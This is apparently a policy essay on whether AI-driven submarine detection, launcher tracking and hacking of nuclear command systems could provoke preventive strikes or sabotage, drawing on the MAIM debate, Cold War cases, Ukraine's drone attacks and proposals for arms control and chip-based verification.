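China has hedged on a larger scale. It has built hundreds of new silos, put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, and moved toward launch on warning. Its stockpile has grown from about 260 warheads in 2016 to about 620, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites a projection of around 1,500 by 2035. Because these forces face different threats, a breakthrough in one kind of AI would leave most of this protection in place.

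Fear of a disarming strike is hard to separate from other possible motives for China's nuclear build-up. China may also want to overwhelm American missile defences, discourage American intervention in a war over Taiwan, or have an arsenal that matches its status. Its leaders have not explained the build-up in detail.

The United States faced a milder threat of this kind in the late 1970s, when officials feared that accurate Soviet missiles could destroy most American missile silos. President Carter planned to shuttle 200 new missiles among 4,600 shelters. President Reagan cancelled the plan and eventually put 50 of the missiles in existing silos. The United States relied on its submarines and bombers to compensate for the silos' vulnerability.

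### How much a few cases can prove

In these four main cases, a nuclear-armed state had reason to think an important part of its force was becoming vulnerable: American silos, Soviet submarines, Soviet mobile missiles and the Chinese arsenal. None of the threatened states is known to have bombed the rival's programme. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a good hedge usually left the threatened state better off than a strike.

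Four cases without an attack suggest that frequent attacks are unlikely, but they are too few to rule out occasional ones. If states in this position attacked a quarter of the time, there would be a 32% chance of seeing no attack in four independent cases. If they attacked half the time, the chance would be 6%. The cases are also not fully independent, because the same three governments appear throughout.

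The threatened states may also not have known how exposed they were. If Long and Green are right that experts underestimated American tracking, Soviet leaders may have underestimated parts of it too, despite Walker's information. A government that does not know its launchers are exposed has no reason to attack, so its inaction would not be evidence of what a better-informed government would do.

Sabotage can also stay secret. Investigators found Stuxnet only after it had spread beyond its target. A more careful operation against a rival's sensor network might have looked like faulty equipment, and neither side would have had much reason to publicise it. The evidence that no state responded with open bombing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that none responded with sabotage.

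All of these threats developed over years, so the cases provide little evidence of how a state would react to a sudden improvement in software.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russian nuclear assets

Ukraine has attacked parts of a nuclear superpower's strategic forces on that country's own territory, which no Cold War government did. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, and targeted another near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Satellite images showed damage at Armavir. Ukraine regarded the radars as part of Russia's war effort, but they are also meant to detect incoming nuclear missiles, and the United States told Ukraine it was worried.

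On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from lorries hidden near Russian air bases. Many of the targets were nuclear-capable bombers of types Russia had used to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten.

Russia did not use nuclear weapons in either case. Its negotiators still met Ukrainian ones in Istanbul the day after the attack on the bombers. Five days after the attack, Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine and called this a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". It also appears to have moved bombers to more distant bases.

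These events weaken the claim that any attack on nuclear forces will quickly lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed up with a disarming strike, so Russia had no need to launch its missiles before it lost them. Russia also still had its silos, mobile launchers and submarines. The same damage would have seemed more threatening to Russia during a crisis with the United States, which could have exploited a gap in Russia's radar coverage.

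### What governments say would cross the line

The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2018 said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". It listed attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, and warning systems. The next review, in 2022, dropped the list and said more generally that nuclear weapons also deter a narrow range of other attacks with strategic effects.

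Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed nuclear use if an enemy attacked critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The version President Putin approved in November 2024 keeps this condition and adds another, which allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross its border. It also lowers the threshold for a nuclear response to conventional aggression, from a threat to the state's existence to a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity.

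| Rival's action | United States, 2018 | Russia, 2020 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking nuclear forces or their command system | Could justify nuclear use | Could justify nuclear use if it would disrupt a nuclear response |
| Attacking warning sensors | Could justify nuclear use | Not listed separately, but the same condition could cover it |
| Finding or following submarines and mobile launchers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
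| Building a system to find them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Neither Russia nor China therefore declares detection alone to be a reason for nuclear use. Russia's doctrine comes closest. It lists a rival's deployment of missile defences among the dangers that nuclear deterrence is meant to counter, but does not make such a deployment a condition for using nuclear weapons. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so it declares no such threshold.

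These documents are poor guides to what leaders will do. The attack on the Armavir radar arguably came close to meeting Russia's 2020 condition, although losing one radar would not have stopped Russia from retaliating. The drones that hit the bombers took off inside Russia, so they did not cross its border. Governments write such conditions loosely enough to threaten a response without having to carry it out. The documents also barely cover when a government would use sabotage or conventional bombs, which are the more likely means of attacking an AI programme.

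### Automating retaliation

A state that doubts that its weapons or leaders would survive a first strike can also make retaliation more automatic. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the less confidence a state has in its second strike, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous parts of its nuclear forces. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to do this than the United States. He also links Russia's weakness in conventional weapons to its interest in uncrewed nuclear systems such as Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

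The Soviet Perimeter system is the best historical example of a state responding to such a threat with automation. Some of the vulnerable teams in the wargame by Schneider and colleagues also chose to automate. There is little other evidence, and Horowitz says it is too early for an empirical test.

He also gives reasons for doubt. Leaders want to control when nuclear weapons are used, and armed forces want systems that work. Warning software has no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so engineers would have to train it on simulated ones. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly signaled an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as a malfunction. An automated system might not have had anyone in his position.

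Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest while a technology is new and people trust it too much. Later they may trust it too little, and with experience their expectations should come closer to what it can do. If he is right, the worst time for a state to discover that its submarines are exposed is soon after AI has become good enough to seem reliable, because the state would then be tempted to automate in a hurry.

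A government might also automate its forces to make its threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read a future scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries that helped Estonia. Some read an ambiguous threat, some an explicit nuclear threat under human control, and some a nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out.

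Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than ambiguous ones, and people were more willing to give in to them. All three studies also found some evidence that automation made nuclear threats more credible or more effective, though the results were inconsistent. The experiments suggest that a state that automated its forces out of fear might then find the system useful for coercion, and so be reluctant to give it up, but they did not test whether vulnerable states automate their forces.

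Automation also had drawbacks for the state making the threat. Compared with an ambiguous threat, an automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous and raised support for military spending. The public, but not the members of parliament, also thought that automation made accidental nuclear use more likely.

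## Could a rival see such a programme and stop it by sabotage?

The best-known argument that states will sabotage each other's AI programmes is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that if one state bids for sole control of superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every field), its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. The rivals would fear the state's new weapons if it kept control of the AI, and the AI itself if the state lost control. Since every state can foresee the sabotage, none should make the bid. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on stopping the project before it succeeds rather than on punishing an attack afterwards, as nuclear deterrence does.

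Several of the weapons they expect from superintelligence would undo nuclear deterrence. Besides the transparent ocean and the tracking of mobile launchers, they list advanced missile defences, crippling cyberattacks, electromagnetic-pulse weapons and new kinds of drone.

States would escalate from espionage to covert operations that spoil training runs, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people.

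Every step after espionage requires a target to damage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot for a state to easily put underground. A program that detects submarines by sound may not need hardware or data centres on that scale.

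### Small programs, large sensor networks

Suppose a sonar program has 100 million parameters (the numbers a neural network learns) and trains on 100 billion short snippets of sound. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per snippet, or 6 × 10¹⁹. One modern AI chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would finish in under two days. A general-purpose model that needs 10²⁶ calculations would take 100,000 such chips about a month.

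Even if the sonar program needed a thousand times as much training as this, 100 chips in an ordinary computer room could do it in two and a half weeks. The finished program would take up about 200 megabytes, so a navy could keep copies at dozens of sites. Once a copy existed elsewhere, bombing the computers that trained the program would achieve almost nothing.

The sensors are much harder to hide than the software. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes a similar difference within nuclear weapons programmes. Enriching uranium takes large plants that outsiders can detect, while the last stages of building a weapon can take place in a small laboratory, so inspectors have long concentrated on the material and the plants. A state worried about its submarines would likewise learn more by counting a rival's cables, drones and satellites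 than by looking for its software.

| Capability | What a rival could see | What it would probably miss | What it could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Cable-laying ships, seabed arrays, large drones, trials at sea | The software, and how quiet a submarine it can detect | Cables, drones, shore stations |
| Tracking mobile launchers | Satellites, their orbits and their ground stations | The software, and how often decoys fool it | Satellites and ground stations |
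| Hacking command networks | Perhaps a data centre that also serves ordinary customers | The team, the flaws it has found and the access it has gained | Very little, though it can repair its own flaws |

A rival can learn more from a programme's trials than from its hardware. A navy cannot know that its sensor network works until it has sent its own submarines past the sensors many times. Other trials are easier to hide. A satellite agency can test tracking software on its own army's lorries, and outsiders would see only a satellite in its usual orbit. Hackers can practise on a copy of the target's software in a closed room.

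Seeing a sensor does not reveal its purpose, either. NASA's ICESat-2 satellite is an example. It uses a laser to measure the height of ice to within 2.5 centimetres and also tracks the height of the sea, according to *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection* (Lisman, 2019), a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An American missile submarine moving at 10 metres a second, 100 metres down, raises the surface above it by 1.6 centimetres.

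The satellite poses no real threat to missile submarines, because they patrol slowly. The hump's height falls with the square of the submarine's speed, so at 5 knots it would be about a millimetre, far too small to pick out among waves. But a suspicious planner who compared only the first two numbers might worry, and would worry more if a rival launched a sharper version.

The software is even more ambiguous. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. An outsider could tell them apart only by examining the code and training data, which no state wants to show because they would reveal military and commercial secrets. A program that finds whales or counts lorries for a shipping company performs many of the same tasks as one that finds submarines or missile launchers.

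Hacking may not require a separate programme. Allison and Herzog note that companies make general-purpose models good at mathematics, coding and science because those skills sell, and that this also makes the models more useful for weapons work. Their argument is about designing nuclear weapons, but it applies even better to hacking, since looking for flaws is part of ordinary programming. To stop such a capability, a rival would have to sabotage a large part of another country's AI industry.

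### How much damage would sabotage do?

Losing a few parts would damage some sensor networks far more than others. The Chinese study of the Miyako Strait implied that anywhere from 2 to 25 seabed arrays could cover its 250 kilometres. Losing one array would open half the strait if there were only two, or a gap of about 10 kilometres if there were 25. Even the smaller gap would help a submarine whose crew knew where to find it. By contrast, losing ten of the 8,800 small radar satellites in the earlier calculation would cut coverage by about 0.1 per cent.

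Repeated sabotage could delay a programme even if the owner repaired all the damage. If a network needs two years of work and each attack destroys six months' worth, one attack a year would roughly double the time to completion. The threatened state could use the extra two years to build decoys or quieten its submarines, but it would every time have to avoid being caught or survive the consequences.

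Low odds of success might not deter a saboteur. In the same volume, Karl Mueller explains that they do so only if the attacker stands to lose something by trying, and with some attacks on AI it would lose very little. Saboteurs could target researchers, training data or equipment. Quieter attacks are easier to deny than a missile strike, but Mueller thinks attacks small enough to deny may also do less damage. Seabed cables may be an exception, because fishing gear and anchors often break them by accident and the owner might not be sure that anyone had attacked.

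Stealing the software could be more useful than damaging it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Stealing a superintelligence would mainly help the thief catch up, but stealing sonar software would also let it test its own defences. A navy could play the stolen program recordings of its own submarines, learn which sounds gave them away and design decoys to match. It might also find that the program was much less capable than it had feared.

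### Why the owner would keep quiet

Hacking and some other military capabilities can lose their value once an enemy knows about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call such capabilities clandestine. Their examples include the American tracking of Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s, which Washington kept secret because it feared that Moscow would make the boats quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States lost much of its ability to track the submarines and took years to recover part of it.

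States sometimes reveal such capabilities anyway, for political advantage. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), find that states are more likely to do so when they could duplicate the capability and when the adversary might struggle to counter it. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released its recordings of Soviet air-defence radio. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing Soviet procedures and encryption would have been expensive. It did not reveal CANOPY WING, its programme against Soviet command links, apparently because Moscow could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

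By that reasoning, a state has most reason to hide a hacking capability. It cannot hide radar satellites, so it loses less by admitting that it tracks vehicles, though it would still hide which decoys fool its software. The case for hiding submarine detection is less clear, because building quieter submarines takes many years. But a rival navy can change its patrol areas or buy decoys much sooner, so a state with such a system would probably hide how well it works.

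A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft were effective while feeding it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Such partial disclosure is good for deterrence, but it would be dangerous with submarine detection, because the rival would know that its submarines were exposed but not how to protect them. That would make sabotage look better than hedging.

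Secrecy can also mislead a government about its own capabilities. Green and Long report that very few American officials can see all of their country's secret programmes. In classified war games, players may have to trust that a capability exists and works, which one organiser called "magic pixie dust". Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a weapon may perform badly if its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. A president could therefore have too much confidence in a submarine-detection system, or approve a new sensor network without knowing why it would alarm Beijing.

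Lisman argues that better submarine detection is unlikely to upset deterrence unless the rival learns about the sensors and how accurately they track its submarines. The argument holds for preventive attack but is less reassuring about a crisis, because a state unaware of its weakness may refuse to back down, as Gartzke and Lindsay argued about hacking.

A late discovery could also lead to a much less selective attack. Lisman warns that a state that found hidden sensors tracking its submarines might strike suspect ships, aircraft and satellites indiscriminately, because it could not tell which carried the sensors. It might then mistakenly destroy a satellite that its rival used for nuclear command. Keeping the programme secret makes an early attack less likely, but an attack after a leak could be harder to contain.

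### Fear of systems that do not work

Some developers, instead of hiding their work, claim far more than they can deliver. In 2019 Lisman doubted two of the Chinese projects that have caused alarm. One was the satellite laser meant to find submarines 500 metres down, which probably needed more power than existing lasers could provide. The other was a superconducting magnetic detector that press reports implied gave China an insurmountable lead, although a Japanese-led team had demonstrated a similar device in 2000. A laboratory that wants funding has reason to publicise claims like these and the more recent 5% figure for a submarine's chance of escape.

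Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more to stability than what it can do, and advises the leading state not to oversell the technology. He doubts that the US government could keep expectations down, because companies promote their AI to attract investors. That problem is probably smaller for sonar, which few private investors follow, than for general-purpose models that might be good at hacking.

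Appearances can mislead experts too. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried missiles and antennas on deck, while American ships with better weapons kept their missiles inside the hull. A long row of seabed sensors might impress foreign observers in the same way, however well or badly its software worked.

A navy is well placed to check claims about detecting its own submarines by sonar. It knows how loud they are and can put the numbers into the sonar equation, or listen to them with its own equipment. It is much less able to check a claim that a rival's AI has broken into its command network. If its engineers find nothing, either the claim is false or the intruder has evaded them. An exaggerated claim about hacking may therefore be harder to disprove than one about sonar.

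### Do the objections to MAIM apply to narrow AI?

MAIM requires states to know how far their rivals have got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can make up for less hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Arnold also expects work to spread across many laboratories and sites. He warns that a state spying on a rival to monitor its progress can use the same access to steal its secrets, so espionage may increase tension.

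Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence and say that the problem would exist without MAIM. They want states to verify where chips are and to use AI to help inspect data centres. These measures could work for models that need 100,000 chips, but they would not find a sonar program that needed 100, or show whether a large commercial model had been used to look for flaws in a nuclear command network. Arnold's objection is therefore stronger for narrow software, but weaker for the sensors, which take years to install and mostly stay where outsiders can count them.

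Even with sensors in plain view, mistakes would be common. Suppose 5% of foreign ocean-monitoring projects are secretly meant for hunting missile submarines, and an intelligence agency correctly identifies 90% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be real threats, so a government that sabotaged every flagged project would mostly damage harmless ocean research.

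Wildeford and Delaney raise a different problem, which is where to draw the line. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step seems worth a war. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that there is no precise moment at which superintelligence arrives and that what matters is the gap between the two countries. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help would stand out. They also think vague lines can deter. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said how destructive it would have to be.

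Sonar has no comparable turning point. Each 6 dB improvement would halve the time that Stefanick's search takes, but it is hard to say how many such improvements would justify sabotage, and the rival could not observe any of them. The rival could instead draw its line at something physical, such as a seabed array outside its own submarine base. That line would be much clearer than any for superintelligence, but the state running the programme could improve its software without crossing it.

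Narrow sensor systems fit MAIM better on speed. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that AI could improve itself to superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this process at months to years. An ocean-wide sensor network or a large satellite constellation would also take years to build, however good the software was. Hacking could be faster, because a new model might be able to find security flaws as soon as its training ended.

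Recovery is a bigger problem, because a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney note. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr add that a state gains little by giving in to the threat, since stopping its programme would leave it about as badly off as having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still help, because it could push the rival towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. They want to rely on it only for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

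Sabotage is a weak response to narrow software. A navy could restore a damaged sonar program from a copy within hours, so the attack might not gain even a week. Destroying the sensors in a seabed network would gain more time, which the threatened state could use to make its submarines harder to find. By contrast, a country that delays a rival's superintelligence by two years may still have no defence ready when the delay ends.

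The most serious objection to sabotage is the risk of escalation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the RAND team's argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Their review warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would carry out its threat, because its leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

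Hendrycks and Khoja think that clear steps, starting with mild sabotage, would make escalation less likely than in a race without rules. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who is responsible. But a victim that blames the wrong country may retaliate against it.

Sabotaging seabed sensors probably carries less risk of escalation than bombing a data centre in California or Guizhou, because there may be only a few sensors, they have no crews, and many lie outside the owner's territory. Attacking satellites is riskier than attacking sensors because, as Lisman warns, it could damage nuclear command. If the threat is hacking by general-purpose models, the RAND objection applies in full, since the targets would be the same data centres as in MAIM.

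A state would also find it harder to justify sabotaging narrow AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, so that sabotage would be self-defence, and they expect international norms to change accordingly. But navies have followed each other's missile submarines since the 1960s without treating it as an act of war. Third countries would also have less reason to want a sonar program stopped, because it cannot escape human control.

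Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose open preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI or stealing their best models. Russia would have more options against submarine detection, because it could interfere with sensors in the Barents Sea without advanced AI or an attack on anyone's territory. It could do much less about an American model that had found a way into its command network, and it might never learn that this had happened.

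## What would make a preventive attack less likely?

The threatened state can most directly make a preventive attack less likely by making its nuclear forces harder to find and destroy. It can do this without any other state's agreement, but some methods frighten its rival.

### Which hedges alarm the other side?

Hedging was usually the cheapest option in the earlier calculation, but that calculation left out how the rival would react.

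| Hedge | Main cost | How the owner can test it | What the rival has to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quieter submarines | Years of work and new hulls | Listen to its own boats | Little |
| Decoys and netting | Low | Try them on its own detection software | Little, though weapons become harder to count |
| Jamming sensors | Low to moderate | Jam its own satellites and sonar | Losing sight of war preparations in a crisis |
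| Keeping more launchers in the field | Wear, accidents and looser control of warheads | Search for them with its own satellites | Missiles that look ready to fire |
| Extra command links | Moderate | Cut links during exercises | Very little |
| More nuclear weapons | High | Estimate how many would survive | A larger force for a first strike |
| Launch on warning | Minutes to decide | Drills, but never a real attack | Nuclear war by mistake |

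Enlarging the arsenal is the measure most obviously likely to alarm a rival. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, leaving five on average. Building another 100 launchers would raise the average to ten, as would using decoys to cut the attacker's chance against each launcher to 90%, but only the extra launchers would double the force that the rival would face in a first strike. More launchers may not even work. In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller points out that if sensors can find every launcher, each new one becomes a target as soon as it is deployed.

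She also suggests defending the nuclear forces directly, with interceptors as well as concealment. A defence that stops only half the incoming warheads would still leave cities devastated, but it can work quite well for silos. If an attacker fires two warheads at each of 100 silos and each warhead works 90% of the time, one silo survives on average. If interceptors stop half the warheads, about 30 survive. Short-range interceptors beside a silo field should therefore worry a rival much less than a national missile defence, provided the rival can see that they cannot protect cities.

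Jamming is also cheap, but a state would probably save its jammers for a crisis, when its launchers leave their garrisons. The rival would then lose sight of the launchers just when it most wanted to know whether crews were preparing to fire. Decoys that are always in place avoid this problem.

A rival can also get used to a force that always keeps some launchers in the field, whereas a sudden departure from garrison can look like preparation for war. If China kept a third of its 132 long-range mobile launchers out at all times, an attacker planning a surprise strike would have 44 moving targets to find. This would weaken political control over the weapons, because the launchers would add little to China's second strike unless they carried their warheads, most of which China now stores separately.

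Tougher command links have the fewest drawbacks. An extra radio route or a spare command post makes retaliation more certain without making a first strike more powerful.

Fail-safe reviews, the independent safety checks that the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends, can help find the weak points. Earlier reviewers could assume that engineers had tested a system adequately and that it would behave as designed, but those assumptions may fail once AI is involved. The reviews aim to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. But a state that fears a disarming strike worries that an authorised order will not get through, so a review would have to test for that as well to make a preventive attack less tempting. The state could announce that it had held a review but could not reveal the flaws it found, so the rival would have to take most of the review on trust.

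Launch on warning is quick to adopt but a poor defense against hacking, because it depends on the satellites and links that a hacker would attack. The danger from false alarms also adds up over time. If each of two countries had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of launching because of a false alarm, the chance that at least one would do so within 30 years would be about 6%.

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and declare that their weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. This is good advice for a state whose submarines are safe, but a state that doubts its forces would survive is unlikely to take it. Better protection for those forces probably has to come first.

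Gottemoeller expects the major powers to become vulnerable to one another, a condition she calls "transparency parity". She writes that one might argue it would be stable as long as no country pulled ahead, and she wants the United States to keep competing. The argument is weak, because if two states could each disarm the other, each might strike first for fear that the other would, as Schelling described. She also expects some countries to gain lopsided advantages before parity is reached, and a state that is temporarily behind has the strongest motive for a preventive attack.

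### Could states agree not to hunt submarines or track launchers?

Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. She describes three kinds of agreement. States could promise not to target each other's second-strike forces, which she calls giving them sanctuary. They could exchange information about those forces and even discuss how to ensure they could survive an attack. They could also limit particular weapons or technologies, partly to make that promise more believable.

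A promise about targeting is easy to make but has almost no value by itself. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but neither could verify that the other had complied, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. By contrast, each side could watch for violations of a promise about where submarines and sensors may go.

Under one version, the United States would keep its attack submarines out of part of the Barents Sea, and Russia would keep its missile submarines inside that area. Arms-control specialists proposed sanctuaries of this kind during the Cold War. Russia could check compliance with its own sensors, although American submarines would be hard to detect for the same physical reasons that Russian ones are. If Russia had a 30% chance of detecting each intrusion, it would probably miss a single one but would have an 83% chance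 of detecting at least one of five. The United States would therefore find it hard to hide routine tracking of Russian missile submarines.

A small sanctuary would make missile submarines easier to find if the agreement collapsed, which would be most likely at the start of a war. Stefanick's ten attack submarines, which needed about 180 days to search 3 million square kilometres, would need only about 60 days to search 1 million.

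If the United States promised to stay out of the bastions where Russia and China keep their missile submarines, it would lose intelligence. If they believed the promise, it would also free their ships for other work, because the U.S. threat to the Soviet bastions had forced the Soviet navy to keep ships at home. China could also use a sanctuary to shelter the attack submarines it would need in a war over Taiwan. In the South China Sea, where several governments have competing claims, agreeing to a sanctuary might look like accepting China's claim.

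Restraint in tracking mobile launchers is harder to define, because any agreement would have to distinguish tracking missiles from counting them. States need to see each other's missiles to count them, and arms-control treaties have generally banned interference with the satellites used for this. Gottemoeller suggests extending that protection to the new sensor networks, but then states could not jam the satellites that threaten their launchers.

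The 1991 START treaty provides a precedent for counting mobile launchers without tracking them. The United States could ask the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to display the launchers at a base, with the garrison roofs open, so that satellites could count them. A modern agreement might permit occasional images but limit the number of satellites with moving-target radar, or require their owner to switch the radar off over missile deployment areas. The state below could check to some extent whether the radar was off, because radar transmissions can be detected, but it could not tell whether a camera satellite was taking pictures.

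### What would a pledge not to hack NC3 involve?

States could also promise to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks. To be useful, the promise would have to ban spying as well as sabotage, because a state that finds an intruder may not be able to tell which it is facing. States would then lose a possible source of warning that an enemy was about to launch. The promise might also be awkward to make, because one of the possible ways to defend nuclear forces that Gottemoeller lists is interfering with the attacker's command systems.

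Each state could look for violations in its own networks, without inspectors. But finding none would prove little, and any intruder it did find might come from a third country. The states would also have to agree on which systems were off limits. A detailed list would show an enemy where to look, but without that detail the states would be likely to dispute whether the list covered satellites and radio links that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A government might even claim that a conventional network was nuclear in order to protect it.

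The pledge would still give a state a reason to investigate and complain before it retaliated. It would also make the consequences worse for a state caught breaking it. The benefits are modest, but the pledge requires no new equipment, and a state could keep searching for intruders as before.

Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI in command systems from taking actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might, for example, stop a targeting program from selecting a nuclear command post during a conventional war. This would reduce the risk of an accidental attack, but a government that wanted to attack deliberately could remove the firebreak.

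### Why software is so hard to limit

Older nuclear treaties worked partly because inspectors could count silos, submarines and bombers. Sensors are harder to limit this way because the same sensor can serve both conventional and nuclear purposes. A seabed array near Taiwan might be meant to detect attack submarines, missile submarines or both, and a radar satellite can track a tank as well as a nuclear launcher. Banning these sensors would weaken conventional defences that states value every day, to protect against a disarming strike that may never come.

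Limiting only the software would not restrict those defences, but nobody can count copies of a program or tell from outside how well it works. Limits on sensors would become less effective as the software improved. Suppose a treaty allowed 100 underwater arrays. If sound spreads as in the earlier sonar example, a 6 dB gain from software would let them cover as much water as 400 did before, without any visible violation.

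Gottemoeller accepts that older treaties' limits on hardware will not be enough. She hopes the same sensors and data analysis will improve verification. They should help inspectors find the ground stations of hidden satellites or unusual cable-laying, but they will not show what an algorithm can recognise. Location is probably the most workable basis for a limit. A ban on seabed arrays near the other side's submarine bases would leave each country free to defend its own coast, and either could send ships or drones to look for violations.

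Gottemoeller wants governments to begin with frank discussions, using military staff talks or unofficial meetings if formal negotiations are impossible. These discussions would not bind anyone, but they could correct an exaggerated fear or help a government learn, before much of the equipment is in place, which of its projects the other side finds most threatening.

### Could AI chips prove what they were used for?

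Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose checking the computing instead of the sensors. Their report, commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes a system called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which would put a second processor beside each advanced AI chip, inside a case designed to detect or resist tampering. The processor would record facts about the work, such as how much computing a training run used, and issue statements that other countries could verify, without revealing the model or its data. It could also block work that broke an agreed rule.

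Aarne and Petrie consider a "sovereignty guarantee", under which a state could keep improving its AI but would promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. This is almost exactly the assurance a threatened state would want, but they think it would be extremely hard to verify. States could restrict some known threats without special chips, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile defences in 1972. Excluding threats that nobody has thought of would eventually require outsiders to monitor a country's whole research system. That might be possible, though still very intrusive, if AI running on flexHEG chips did most of the research.

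Both sides would also need to trust the system's hardware. China and the United States might each supply a processor and require the two to give the same answers, so that neither had to trust the other's design. The report gives an increase from 5% to 10% in the cost of a chip as an example of what this duplication might add. States would also need inspectors in factories, a register of chips and data centres, and intelligence agencies looking for secret ones.

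Small models are the main gap. Aarne and Petrie would examine about one finished device in 1,000 in detail. If a cheat tampered with 1,000 devices during manufacture, this check would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. If a navy tampered with only the 100 chips it needed for a sonar program, the chance would be about 10%. Other checks would raise these odds, but the navy might not need to tamper with any chips, because the proposal would probably exempt consumer graphics cards. Aarne and Petrie also accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would remain.

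The hardware might still help at a known site. A naval research centre could use it to show that its registered chips had not trained a large model on sonar recordings. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar arrangement for a biology laboratory. But such an arrangement works only if the data cannot leave the building, and a navy could copy its recordings to another computer far more easily than it could move a seabed array.

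Size is less of a problem for hacking, because the best tools may be large general-purpose models. But Aarne and Petrie note that defenders and attackers search for software flaws in the same way, and the chip cannot distinguish the two. A rule against finding flaws would also stop a state from repairing its own command network.

Their other kind of assurance, a balance-of-power guarantee, may work better against the threat of hacking. States could cap the computing used to train models, give each other a veto over new training runs, or share access to the leading models. Aarne and Petrie describe mutual vetoes as similar to MAIM but less violent, since a state could delay a rival's training without bombing it. Sharing access would let the weaker state search its own command system for flaws with the same model its rival might use against it. That would remove much of the gap in capability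 that makes hacking frightening, although the weaker state could also use the model to hack the stronger one.

The stronger state would have to give up part of its lead, and it would probably prefer to offer a narrower promise about nuclear forces. Aarne and Petrie explain that a lagging state might refuse that promise because, by the time an unforeseen threat appeared, it could be far behind in technology and wealth and have much less power to demand new limits. Verifying today's computing does not solve this commitment problem.

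### What have the United States and China agreed?

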